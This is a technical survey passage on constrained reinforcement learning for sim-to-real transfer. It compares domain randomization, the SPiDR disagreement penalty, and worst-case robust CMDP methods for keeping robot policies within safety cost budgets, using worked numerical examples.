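Suppose training uses two equally likely friction values, and a policy has a cost return of 10 on the grippy floor and 40 on the slippery one. The mean is 25, which meets a budget of 25. If the real floor is the slippery one, the cost return is 40 in every deployment, with no runs on the grippy floor to lower the mean.

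Reward pushes policies toward this outcome because the best policy tends to use its whole budget. Its costs then average exactly 25 over the sampled floors, so at least one floor must be over budget unless the cost is the same on every floor. A policy with memory could work out which floor it is on and drive more carefully on the slippery one, but the constraint doesn't require it to.

### When the real system is outside the range

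The real system may also differ from every simulator in the range. Queeney and Benosman (2023) measured the effect of such differences in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on five tasks with a simulated cart, walker and four-legged robot, allowing 100 unsafe steps per 1,000, then tested the policies under altered physics. One version of domain randomization trained on some of the altered simulators used in the test, while another varied a different parameter from the one that changed in the test.

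| Training | Policies within budget in the tests | Reward relative to ordinary training | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Randomized over the right parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Randomized over another parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Randomizing the wrong parameter hardly helped. Even with the right one, about a quarter of the policies exceeded the budget. A constraint on the average would allow this, though imperfect training may account for some of the failures.

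Widening the range of simulator settings doesn't always keep a policy within its budget. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with throttle limits drawn from 0.4 to 0.6, then from wider ranges, the widest being 0.1 to 0.9. The car exceeded its budget in the test simulator with every range. The training simulator left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, and varying the throttle limit can't reproduce them.

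Widening the randomization ranges too far can also worsen task performance. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a walking humanoid's error in following a forward speed command was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with medium ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) likewise reports that widening the ranges often helps at first and can then reduce the gains. Neither study measured constraint cost.

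Randomizing the simulator too widely can do more damage when the policy has a budget. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) warns that broad randomization can introduce scenarios no policy can solve. If one floor in 20 is so slippery that every policy spends 500 steps in hazards, that floor alone adds 25 to the mean cost and uses up the entire budget of 25.

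#### A counterexample with accurate simulators

As and colleagues also constructed a problem in which domain randomization fails even though every simulator is close to reality. The agent makes one choice and then stays forever in one of two states. The first gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the second gives neither. With a simulator error of 0.1, the probabilities of reaching the costly state are:

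| Action | In every simulator | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Cautious | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that reaches the costly state collects 99 units of discounted cost. The budget is $0.6 \times 99 = 59.4$. In simulation, the risky action just meets the budget and earns more reward, so the trained policy takes it. Its real cost is $0.7 \times 99 = 69.3$, which exceeds the budget. The cautious action would have met the budget exactly, with a real cost of 59.4.

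The construction works for any error up to 0.25, but the overshoot is 99 times the error, so an error of 0.001 adds only about 0.1. Because the simulators in this example are all identical, averaging does not cause the failure. Requiring the policy to meet the constraint in each simulator separately would have allowed the same risky action.

### Limiting the mean, the tail or every simulator

Where the simulators do cover the real system, a stricter constraint can prevent a low cost on one floor from offsetting a high cost on another. A tail constraint applies the budget to the average over the worst simulators, such as the worst half. The strictest option applies the budget to each simulator. Suppose a robot could drive at three speeds on four equally likely floors:

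| Policy | Goals per episode | Cost return on each floor | Mean | Mean of worst half | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 24 | 5, 15, 30, 50 | 25 | 40 | 50 |
| Medium | 21 | 2, 8, 18, 32 | 15 | 25 | 32 |
| Slow | 19 | 0, 4, 12, 24 | 10 | 18 | 24 |

With a budget of 25, a constraint on the mean allows the fast policy, the tail constraint allows the medium one, and only the slow policy stays within budget on every floor. In this example, the medium policy reaches three fewer goals per episode than the fast one, and the slow policy reaches five fewer. These differences depend on how much the floors differ. If all four were nearly alike, the three constraints would select nearly the same policy.

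*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) distinguishes between limiting a planner's average probability of breaking a rule across scenarios and limiting that probability in each scenario. With ten equally likely scenarios, a 5% limit on the average would allow a planner to break the rule half the time in one scenario if it never broke it in the other nine.

Training on the tail goes back to *EPOpt* (2016), which maximizes reward over the worst few percent of sampled simulators. It has no cost budget, and using a very small percentage from the start made learning unstable. Tail cost is also harder to estimate than mean cost, because only a fraction of the simulators count toward it. But caution doesn't always reduce reward. In Queeney and Benosman's tests, a method that gives extra weight to bad outcomes kept 80% of policies within budget, compared with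 74% for its unweighted version, and earned slightly more reward.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied a constraint to every sampled model. They drew $M$ possible versions of the dynamics from a statistical model of their prior knowledge. As new data came in, they trimmed each version to stay within the limits the data allowed, and they required

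$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta \quad \text{for every } m = 1, \dots, M.$$

The guarantee holds only if at least one sampled version is within a distance $\zeta$ of the true system everywhere. The margin $\Delta$ covers the remaining difference. On two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, policies trained this way stayed within budget in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. Policies that met the budget only in a single average model exceeded it on both tasks. This isn't quite a test of the mean constraint, because the cost in an average model can differ from the average cost over many models.

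The number of samples in the proof grows quickly with the number of state variables. If one sample has an 8.2% chance of matching each variable closely enough, the proof needs about 66,000 samples for four variables, and 1.5 billion for eight, to be 95% sure that one matches all of them. The margin is demanding too. It is

$$\Delta = \zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $T$ the episode length, $C_{\max}$ the largest cost of a step and $\sigma_w$ the size of the random noise in the motion. With four variables, 1,000 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 1 cm, keeping the margin to 5 unsafe steps requires a sample within 25 billionths of a metre of the truth. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples are enough in practice, but their proof doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

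*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) offers a different kind of guarantee. It uses sampled environments to limit the probability that a policy falls below a set level of performance in a new environment from the same distribution. None of the samples has to be close to the real system, but the real system must come from that distribution, and a race car does not if the simulator leaves out its tyre forces.

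### Charging for uncertainty

SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization), by As and colleagues, is designed to protect against reality differing from all the simulators. It still constrains the mean cost, but adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators may be wrong.

The derivation starts from the Wasserstein distance between two predictions of the next state, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one prediction into the other. If two deterministic simulators place the robot 1 mm apart, the distance is 1 mm. We write $W_\xi(s,a)$ for the distance between simulator $\xi$ and the real system after action $a$ in state $s$.

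Suppose the expected future cost in the real system changes by at most $L_C$ per unit of distance. Misplacing the next state then changes the expected future cost by at most $L_C\,W_\xi(s,a)$. Adding up these errors along the simulated path, with discounting, gives a limit on the real cost:

$$J_c(\pi, P^*) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c_t + \gamma L_C\, W_\xi(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

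where $P^*$ is the real dynamics. The error is now an extra cost on each step, so ordinary constrained training can handle it. To be safe, As and colleagues replace $W_\xi$ with its largest value over all simulators. They also write the penalty with an additional factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which this argument doesn't need. It makes the policy more cautious but doesn't affect the guarantee.

If $L_C$ is 10 units of cost per metre and every simulated step is off by 1 mm, the penalty is about 0.01 per step, or 1 unit in total after discounting. A budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 is about 2.5 units after discounting, so the penalty takes up 40% of it. $L_C$ may also be much larger than 10. At the sharp edge of a hazard, the cost jumps from 0 to 1, so strictly speaking no finite $L_C$ exists there.

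In the counterexample, the two final states are 1 unit apart and differ by 100 in future cost, so $L_C = 100$. The penalty on the first action is $0.99 \times 100 \times 0.1 = 9.9$. It raises the cautious action's cost from 49.5 to 59.4 and the risky action's from 59.4 to 69.3. These are their real costs, so training now chooses the cautious action.

#### Disagreement as a stand-in

No one can compute this penalty before using the robot, because both $W_\xi$ and $L_C$ depend on the real dynamics. SPiDR instead measures how much randomly drawn simulators differ from one another:

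1. Run the policy in many randomized simulators, as in ordinary domain randomization.
2. At each step, copy the current state and action into $n$ other simulators with parameters drawn from the same range, and run each of them for one step.
3. Compute the variance of each state variable over the $n$ predicted next states, and add up the variances. Call the total $v(s,a)$.
4. Replace the cost $c$ with $c + \lambda v(s,a)$, where the weight $\lambda$ sets the degree of pessimism. (It is not the Lagrange multiplier.)
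5. Continue the original episode, and train on the penalized costs with any constrained algorithm and the original budget.

Suppose the braking robot faces friction coefficients from 0.6 to 0.8. When it brakes as hard as its tyres allow, it loses 0.12 m/s in one control step on the most slippery floor and 0.16 m/s on the least slippery. The simulators' predictions differ, so hard braking incurs a penalty. When the robot brakes at a gentler 5 m/s², it doesn't skid on any floor, so the predictions match. The penalty therefore favors braking earlier and more gently. The robot then needs 0.40 m to stop from 2 m/s, but it can do so on every floor in the range.

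The disagreement penalty has an advantage over tightening the budget because it is larger for policies that spend more time where the physics is uncertain. A tighter budget adds the same extra margin for every policy.

But if the real friction is 0.4, the tyres can slow the robot at no more than 3.9 m/s², and it needs 0.51 m to stop. A robot meant to stop 5 cm short of a hazard ends up 6 cm inside it. Gentle braking gave the same result in every simulator because all of them had enough friction for it.

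#### What the guarantee requires

As and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the penalized budget also meets the real one when the penalty is based on the true mismatch. The proof carries over to $\lambda v$ only if $\lambda v$ is at least as large as that penalty, which can't be determined from the simulators. In the counterexample, the variance is 0.25 for the cautious action and 0.24 for the risky one, so $\lambda$ has to be 39.6 to reproduce the needed penalty of 9.9. If $\lambda$ is smaller, the policy can still take the risky action some of the time, and if it is larger, no policy meets the penalized budget. If the simulators had been exactly right, the correct $\lambda$ would have been zero, but every simulated episode would have looked the same.

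A second theorem does connect disagreement to the true mismatch, under further assumptions. With high probability,

$$\text{largest mismatch} \;\le\; A\,v + B\,\varepsilon + R_n.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are constants, $\varepsilon$ limits how far the real dynamics may be from the average of the simulators, and $R_n$ is the error from sampling only $n$ simulators. Running more simulators shrinks $R_n$ but not the term with $\varepsilon$. The theorem also assumes that the predictions always have some minimum spread, which excludes the case where all the simulators make the same wrong prediction. So a designer still has to know from experience, or from real data, roughly how accurate the simulator is.

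### How SPiDR did in simulation

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on six tasks, with five training runs each. Four used simulated robots from the same family of tasks as the earlier robustness tests, one was the level 2 goal task from Safety Gym, and one was the race car. Policies trained with SPiDR stayed within budget on all six tasks, while policies trained on a single simulator or with ordinary domain randomization exceeded it on every task.

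Domain randomization's complete failure is partly due to the design of the tests, each of which changed something that training had held fixed. For the walker, training varied motor strength, but the test also changed torso length. In the Safety Gym task, training varied the motors, but the test also changed damping and mass. These conditions resemble Queeney and Benosman's wrong-parameter case, so the results don't show how well domain randomization works when its range includes the real system.

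SPiDR's penalty was also based on the training parameters, so it was computed without ever sampling a different torso. Disagreement about motor strength apparently predicted well enough where a different torso would cause trouble, perhaps because both matter most during fast or unstable movements. On the cart and pole, As and colleagues found that $v$ was highest when the pole was nearly upright and the motor was pushing hard. They also found that the average penalty was larger than the measured difference in cost between training and test on all six tasks, although only barely for the humanoid. This check needed the test simulator, which stands in for the real system.

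SPiDR earned reward competitive with the best achievable in the test simulator on four tasks: the humanoid, walker, four-legged robot and race car. Tangri and Calliess later ran SPiDR as a comparison method in other simulated environments. It stayed safe there too but earned less reward than their own method, which could collect up to ten million steps of data from the target system, while SPiDR used none.

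Two further experiments show that the benefit doesn't depend on one training algorithm or type of input. As and colleagues combined domain randomization with Saute RL, which tracks the cost accumulated so far and penalizes the policy once that cost exceeds the budget. On a pole-balancing task, the resulting policy still broke the constraint, but adding a large enough disagreement penalty kept it within budget. In the other experiment, a policy that saw only small greyscale images of the cart and pole also stayed within budget, though the penalty was computed from the simulator's exact state.

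#### Choosing the ensemble size and the weight

The ensemble can be small. When As and colleagues tried sizes from 1 to 128 on three tasks, every size of 8 or more kept the policy within budget. An ensemble of 1 has no variance, so it is the same as ordinary domain randomization. Up to a size of 32, training took only slightly longer than without the penalty.

The weight $\lambda$ is harder to choose. On the pole-balancing task, setting it to 0.6 kept the policy within budget for every range of motor strength tested, with some loss of reward. For a new task, As and colleagues suggest measuring the typical size of $v$ in simulation and choosing $\lambda$ so that $\lambda v$ is about as large as the ordinary cost. They then start with a high $\lambda$ on the real system and lower it until the measured cost is close to the budget.

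The hardware trials used this procedure, and SPiDR stayed within the budget on a race car and a four-legged robot. The first trial is safe only if the starting value of $\lambda$ is high enough, and the designer has to judge what is high enough. Lowering $\lambda$ until the cost approaches the budget also removes the margin that could keep the policy within budget after later changes, such as tyre wear.

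### Other ways to use randomization

Several recent methods use real data or predicted danger to decide how to randomize, but most don't enforce a cost budget. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) start with a narrow range of randomization and widen it in stages. At each stage, they train several networks to estimate future reward and compare the estimates on a small set of data recorded on the real system. Once the estimates agree closely enough, they stop widening the range and use the policy. This avoids trial runs on the robot, but agreement about reward only suggests that the real conditions are familiar, and a policy can exceed its budget even in familiar conditions.

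*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains a network to predict future safety costs for walking robots and uses the predictions to choose which randomized conditions the policy practises more. Neither the reward nor the policy's objective includes the safety cost, so training would not penalize a rewarding gait for being dangerous.

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) does include a budget. Its policy receives an estimate of the real system's properties, based on $N$ samples of real data. The real cost is then at most

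$$d + L_c\,\epsilon(N),$$

where $\epsilon(N)$ is the average error of the estimate and $L_c$ limits how fast the cost changes with that error. If $L_c$ is 50 and the average error is 0.1, a policy with a budget of 25 could have a real cost of 30. Training to a budget of 20 would cover the difference, but only if the designer knows both numbers.

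## Can training for the worst case keep a policy within its budget?

Under domain randomization, a low cost on one floor can make up for a high cost on another. Worst-case training rules this out. The designer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which should contain the true dynamics, and the policy must stay within budget under every member of the set. The result is a robust CMDP:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_c(\pi, P) \le d.$$

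*Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2020) formulated this problem, as did Mankowitz and colleagues in the same year. The problem combines the CMDP with the robust Markov decision process, an older model that protects reward against uncertain dynamics but has no budget. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) points out that a policy that meets the constraint is within budget under every member of the set, and therefore on the real system if the real dynamics are in the set.

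Suppose a robot earns reward by working next to a hazard. On each step it spends there, called an exposed step, it may slip and add one unsafe step to its cost. The designer's best estimate of the probability of a slip is 0.125 per exposed step, but it could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.15. The budget is 25 unsafe steps.

| Training | Exposed steps allowed | Cost at risk 0.10 | Cost at risk 0.125 | Cost at risk 0.15 |
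|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 200 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 30.0 |
| Worst case | 166 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 24.9 |

Worst-case training leaves about 4.2 of the budget unused in the nominal model, which is enough to cover the higher risk. In exchange, the robot gives up 34 exposed steps, or 17% of its working time near the hazard.

Training in the nominal model with a budget of 20.8 would produce the same policy, but the designer would have to know that number in advance. The two approaches also differ when the robot can choose where to work. If the risk at a second site were known to be exactly 0.125, the worst-case constraint would allow 200 exposed steps there, while the tighter budget would allow only 166 at either site.

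Training with a worst-case constraint still requires choosing which dynamics determine the reward. Mankowitz and colleagues define a robust constraint (RC) objective, which maximizes reward in the nominal model, and a robust return, robust constraint (R3C) objective, which maximizes the lowest reward over the set. Both allow the same policies but rank them differently. Suppose two policies meet the worst-case budget. The first reaches 24 goals in the nominal model and 12 under the dynamics that are worst for reward, while the second reaches 20 and 17. The first policy is better under RC, and the second is better under R3C.

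R3C can combine two worst cases that never occur together. For example, reward might be lowest on a thick carpet and cost highest on a wet floor, but no floor is both. Russel and colleagues note that on a real system, rewards and costs come from the same path. They suggest estimating both under the same dynamics, chosen to be the worst for whichever matters more.

### Finding the worst dynamics one state at a time

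To check the constraint, an algorithm has to find the dynamics in the set that give the policy its highest cost. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a proof that evaluating a policy's worst case can be NP-hard for a general set, so no known algorithm is fast on every large problem. The difficulty comes from links between states. For example, if friction is the same everywhere, setting it low at one corner sets it low at every corner, so the algorithm has to weigh the effects along the whole route at once.

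Most methods avoid this by assuming that the set is rectangular, which means that it contains every combination of local choices:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}_{s,a}.$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the set of possible next-state probabilities after action $a$ in state $s$. The name comes from the rectangle, in which any horizontal position can go with any vertical one. A looser version, called s-rectangular, lets the probabilities for different actions in the same state depend on each other, but not those for different states.

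With a rectangular set, finding the worst dynamics becomes an ordinary decision problem. Grand-Clément describes it as the problem of an imaginary opponent who sees the current state and picks the next-state probabilities. Standard dynamic programming solves it. For a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, the algorithm starts from any guess $V_c$ of the expected future cost and repeats this update at every state:

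$$V_c(s) \leftarrow c(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,\pi(s)}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V_c(s').$$

Suppose the robot incurs no cost now and next moves either to clear floor, with an expected future cost of 1, or into a hazard, with an expected future cost of 8. The probability that it slips into the hazard is between 0.10 and 0.15. The update uses 0.15 and gives $0.99 \times (0.15 \times 8 + 0.85 \times 1) = 2.03$, compared with 1.86 at the nominal probability of 0.125. If the clear floor had the higher future cost, the update would use 0.10 instead.

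Mankowitz and colleagues proved that each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 rounds are enough to reduce the error a hundredfold, whatever the first guess was.

Rectangularity also makes the result cautious. Suppose a robot passes two hazards. On a slippery floor, it incurs a cost of 20 at the first hazard, where it must brake, and 4 at the second. On a rough floor, it incurs a cost of 4 at the first hazard and 20 at the second, where its wheels catch. The total is 24 on either floor, within a budget of 25. But a rectangular set also contains a floor that is slippery at the first hazard and rough at the second, where the total is 40, so worst-case training rejects the policy.

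Some of this caution is useful, since real floors can have wet patches. Wang and colleagues note that the worst dynamics in a rectangular set stay the same over time, even if the set allows them to change at every step. A policy that meets the worst-case budget is therefore also safe when friction changes during an episode, as long as the friction stays within the set. But a robot's leg doesn't change length from one step to the next, and protecting against such changes lowers reward without making the robot safer. Grand-Clément shows that rectangularity is in a certain sense the weakest assumption under which dynamic programming works in general, although some special sets without it are also manageable.

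### Tests on simulated robots

Mankowitz and colleagues added both objectives to D4PG and DMPO, the algorithms from their earlier comparison. The uncertainty set for each task contained three versions of the simulator, one of which was the nominal model. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the nominal model. After each action, every simulator in the set computes its own next state from the same starting point.
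2. One network estimates future cost and another estimates future reward. The algorithm trains the cost network toward the highest estimate among the possible next states. It trains the reward network toward the lowest estimate for R3C and the nominal one for RC.
3. The policy changes to increase the estimated reward minus $\lambda$ times the estimated cost.
4. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises if the highest estimated cost is over budget and falls if it is under.

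The highest estimate can come from a different simulator at each step, so the method treats the set of simulators as rectangular. In effect, it trains a walker whose thighs could change length mid-stride. The altered simulators also never run for more than one step at a time, so the cost network has to estimate costs for states that the agent may rarely reach.

The next table gives averages over the same six tasks and altered machines as that comparison, whose results are in the first row.

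| Training | Reward, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Reward, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint in the nominal model only | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Robust reward, ordinary constraint | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| RC | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| R3C | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |
| Average reward over the set, robust constraint | 723 | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |

Making only the reward robust left the overshoot almost unchanged, though it raised the reward by 35 points for D4PG and 87 for DMPO. A walker can learn to keep walking on altered legs without learning to keep its joints under the speed limit. Making the cost robust cut the overshoot by 37% to 47%.

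R3C and RC differ by only 0.01 or 0.02 in overshoot, well below the reported spread of roughly 0.04 to 0.05, so the table doesn't show that either is safer. R3C's advantage is in reward. The robust policies also earned more reward than the ordinary ones, but these scores come from altered machines, where the ordinary policies lost reward too, so they don't rule out that caution reduced reward. On the walker with altered thighs, the robust policies' costs were far below the limit, which Mankowitz and colleagues suggest may mean the policies are too conservative.

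The remaining overshoot is still about half the average budget on these tasks. This may be partly because the tests went far beyond the training set. Of the 55 altered versions, 39 had a parameter value outside the range used in training. For example, the walker trained with a torso of up to 0.34 and was tested with 0.42 to 0.57. The other 16 versions fell between the training values but matched none of them, so the worst-case constraint didn't strictly cover any version tested. The table measures how well worst-case training extrapolates. It can't show how often the policies stayed within budget inside the training set, because the averages mix versions near the training values with versions far from them.

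### Limiting violations during training

The two methods from 2020 share a weakness. They evaluate a policy under its worst dynamics, then update it as if those dynamics were fixed. But the worst dynamics depend on the policy, which *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) also lists as an added difficulty of the robust problem. Suppose a policy has a cost of 40 on a slippery floor and 10 on a rough one. An update based only on the slippery floor might lower the cost there to 20 but raise the cost on the rough floor to 45, so the worst-case cost rises from 40 to 45. Very small updates are less prone to this, because a floor that was clearly the worst before the update will still be the worst after it.

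Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, developed robust constrained policy optimization (RCPO) to limit the damage from each update. It extends CPO, which also keeps each new policy close to the last. One update has four steps:

1. Search the uncertainty set for the dynamics that give the current policy its lowest reward.
2. Under those dynamics, find the policy with the highest predicted reward among those within a divergence $\delta$ of the current one.
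3. Search the set again, this time for the dynamics that are worst for the constraint.
4. Move to the policy closest to the one from step 2 that is predicted to meet the budget under the dynamics from step 3.

CPO handles reward and cost in a single problem, which may have no solution if the current policy is already over budget. RCPO handles them separately, which makes a solution easier to find. It also has no Lagrange multiplier, so it doesn't rely on strong duality, which Wang and colleagues showed may fail in robust problems. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) doesn't rely on strong duality either.

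Sun and colleagues proved a limit on the violation after each update. Restated for costs, and for a current policy that is within budget, it is

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}, P) \;\le\; d + e + \frac{M}{1-\gamma}\Big(3L + \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}, \qquad L = \frac{\sqrt{|A|}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $e$ is the error in estimating the worst-case cost, and $|A|$ is the number of actions. $M$ is at least 1 and grows as the policy's visits to each state vary more over the set. As in the CPO bound, $\epsilon$ measures how much one action by the new policy can change the expected future cost.

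The bound is far too loose to certify a policy. With four actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $L$ is 20,000. The last term then exceeds 400,000 even if $M = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$, although the discounted cost can't exceed 100. Bringing the last term below 1 would require $\delta$ below $6 \times 10^{-14}$, which would make training impractically slow. The theorem does show that the possible violation shrinks as updates get smaller, and a second version shows that it grows with the current policy's violation.

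The experiments are more encouraging, though small. Sun and colleagues ran RCPO five times on each of three problems with a finite number of states, which were a gambling problem, a chain of states and a walk across a frozen lake. RCPO met the constraint on all three. PCPO, which has a constraint but no uncertainty set, violated it in the gambling and lake problems. In a simulated robot task with random noise added to the environment, RCPO also met the constraint and earned much more reward than CPO or PCPO. None of these tests included RC or R3C, so they don't show whether RCPO's extra steps reduce violations compared with these simpler robust methods.

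### Choosing the uncertainty set

Designers usually choose the set by hand, as Mankowitz and colleagues did. This can work well for a parameter with known limits. If a manufacturer guarantees a motor's strength to within 5%, the designer can vary it by 5%.

Russel and colleagues instead build the set from data. For each state and action, they estimate the next-state probabilities from $n$ observed transitions, then include all probabilities within a distance

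$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\alpha}}$$

of the estimate. $|S|$ is the number of states, and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance that the true dynamics lie outside the set. The distance adds up the absolute differences in probability, so it is twice the total variation distance and can't exceed 2. Grand-Clément notes that a policy's worst-case guarantee holds with at least the probability that the set contains the truth, so $\alpha = 0.05$ gives 95% confidence.

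The data requirements grow quickly. With 10 states, 4 actions and $\alpha = 0.05$, 100 observations of each state-action pair give $\rho = 0.52$, so about a quarter of the probability could be assigned to the wrong next states. Reducing that to 1% takes about 68,000 observations of each pair. With 1,000 states, 100 observations of each pair give $\rho = 3.75$, which exceeds the maximum distance of 2, so the set contains all possible dynamics. Russel and colleagues used 100 observations per pair in their inventory test. They published the distribution of returns but not the constraint costs, so the test doesn't show whether their policy stayed within budget.

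The shape of the set matters as much as its size. Wang and colleagues work out the details for a contamination set, in which the next state follows the nominal model with probability $1-\beta$ and can be any state with probability $\beta$. Suppose $\beta = 0.01$ and one distant room contains a pit that the robot can't leave. In the worst case, the robot then has a 1% chance at every step of jumping into the pit from anywhere in the building. With $\gamma = 0.99$, every policy has a worst-case cost of at least about 50, so none can meet a discounted budget of 2.5. A set that varied friction between two limits would avoid this problem because a change in friction can't move a robot across a building in one step.

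*Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (Varagapriya, 2025) measured how the worst-case running cost rises as the set of possible transition probabilities grows. In a problem with seven states, a factory owner decides when to repair a machine, aiming to minimize that cost while keeping the worst-case cost of lost and low-quality production under 170. Increasing a parameter $\sigma$ widens the range of most transition probabilities. At $\sigma = 0.1$, for example, a probability estimated at 0.6 could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.64.

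| $\sigma$ | Lowest worst-case running cost |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.7 |
| 0.03 | 107.9 |
| 0.05 | 122.5 |
| 0.07 | 137.5 |
| 0.1 | 157.8 to 160.0 |
| 0.3 | no policy meets the limit |

Part of this increase would occur even if the owner never changed the policy, because a larger set also raises the worst-case running cost of any given policy. The last row applies to policies that depend only on the machine's current state. If a designer applied a Lagrangian method to such a problem, the multiplier would keep rising without ever producing a safe policy.

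In *Fuz-RL*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that training against the worst case makes policies too conservative and is hard to compute. Their method divides the set of possible dynamics into levels by distance from the nominal model, and a network learns how much weight to give each level in each state. The method can then estimate reward and cost pessimistically without searching for the single worst outcome. Wan and colleagues prove that their problem is equivalent to a robust CMDP if the weights still allow the worst dynamics in the set. The policy is then as cautious as under worst-case training, so it can be less cautious only if the weights exclude those dynamics. They report that adding the method to three existing safe algorithms improved both safety and performance when they disturbed the observations, actions or dynamics.

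The worst-case constraint does not guarantee that a policy stays within budget under dynamics outside the set. A robust policy tends to use its whole budget under the worst dynamics in the set, so violations can begin just past the edge. The robot with 166 exposed steps exceeds its budget once the risk passes 0.151. At a risk of 0.18, its cost is 29.9, still below the 36 of the policy trained only in the nominal model. Similarly, if the braking robot trains for friction coefficients down to 0.6 and leaves just enough room to stop at the hazard's edge from 2 m/s, it stops 3 cm inside the hazard when the coefficient is 0.55.

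## Why is the worst-case problem hard to solve?

The theory behind Lagrangian training assumes that a policy's reward and cost come from the same dynamics. In a robust CMDP, they may come from different dynamics. For example, the worst case for reward might be a thick carpet, while the worst case for cost is a wet floor.

### One robot with two worst cases

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* contains a two-state example. Restated with a cost, it describes a robot that works beside a hazard. Each step at work earns a reward of 1 and adds 1 to the cost. The robot can try to leave. If it succeeds, it rests for one step, with no reward and no cost, and then returns to work. The probability of success is unknown but lies between 0.25 and 0.75. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.5$, a robot that never tries to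 leave has a reward return and a cost return of 2 each. The budget for the cost return is 1.9.

Reward is lowest if attempts to leave usually succeed, because the robot then loses working time. Cost is highest if they usually fail.

| How often the robot tries to leave | Worst-case reward | Worst-case cost | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.00 | 2.00 | No |
| 42% of steps at work | 1.73 | 1.90 | Yes |
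| Always | 1.45 | 1.78 | Yes |

The robot in the middle row is the best one that decides afresh at each step. Trying to leave less often would put it over budget, and trying more often would reduce its reward. But its reward of 1.73 and cost of 1.90 never occur together, because reward and cost both count steps at work. Both are 1.73 at the high success rate and 1.90 at the low one.

Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) explain in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* that finding one set of dynamics that minimizes reward minus $\lambda$ times cost solves a different problem from the worst-case one. In the example, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the minimum is always at the high success rate. A robot that tries to leave 20% of the time therefore appears to have a cost of 1.86, which is within budget, although its worst-case cost is 1.95. Ganguly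 and colleagues instead use a large fixed penalty that applies only to the excess over the budget. At 10 per unit of excess, this robot's penalty at the low success rate is 0.51. That outweighs the extra 0.09 of reward at that rate, so the minimum is at the low rate, where the violation is counted.

### Why no price on cost may work

Lagrangian training relies on strong duality. This means that, for some penalty per unit of cost, the best policy within the budget is also a best policy for an agent that has no budget but has the penalty subtracted from its reward. At any penalty, the highest value of the Lagrangian $L$ is at least the best reward available within the budget. Under strong duality, the two are equal at the right penalty.

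Ordinary CMDPs have this property as long as some policy is strictly under budget, because both returns come from one table. This table, the occupancy measure, lists how much discounted time the policy spends taking each action in each state. Multiplying it by the rewards gives $J_r$, and multiplying it by the costs gives $J_c$. The average of two policies' tables is also the table of some policy. So if we plot every policy with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, the points fill a region with no dents in its upper edge. Maximizing reward minus $\lambda$ times cost means sliding a line of slope $\lambda$ upward until it last touches the region. Because the upper edge has no dents, every useful point on it touches such a line for some $\lambda$.

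With uncertain dynamics, the worst-case reward and the worst-case cost come from different tables, and the edge can have a dent. In the example, the points lie on the curve

$$J_r = \frac{J_c}{3 - J_c}, \qquad 1.78 \le J_c \le 2,$$

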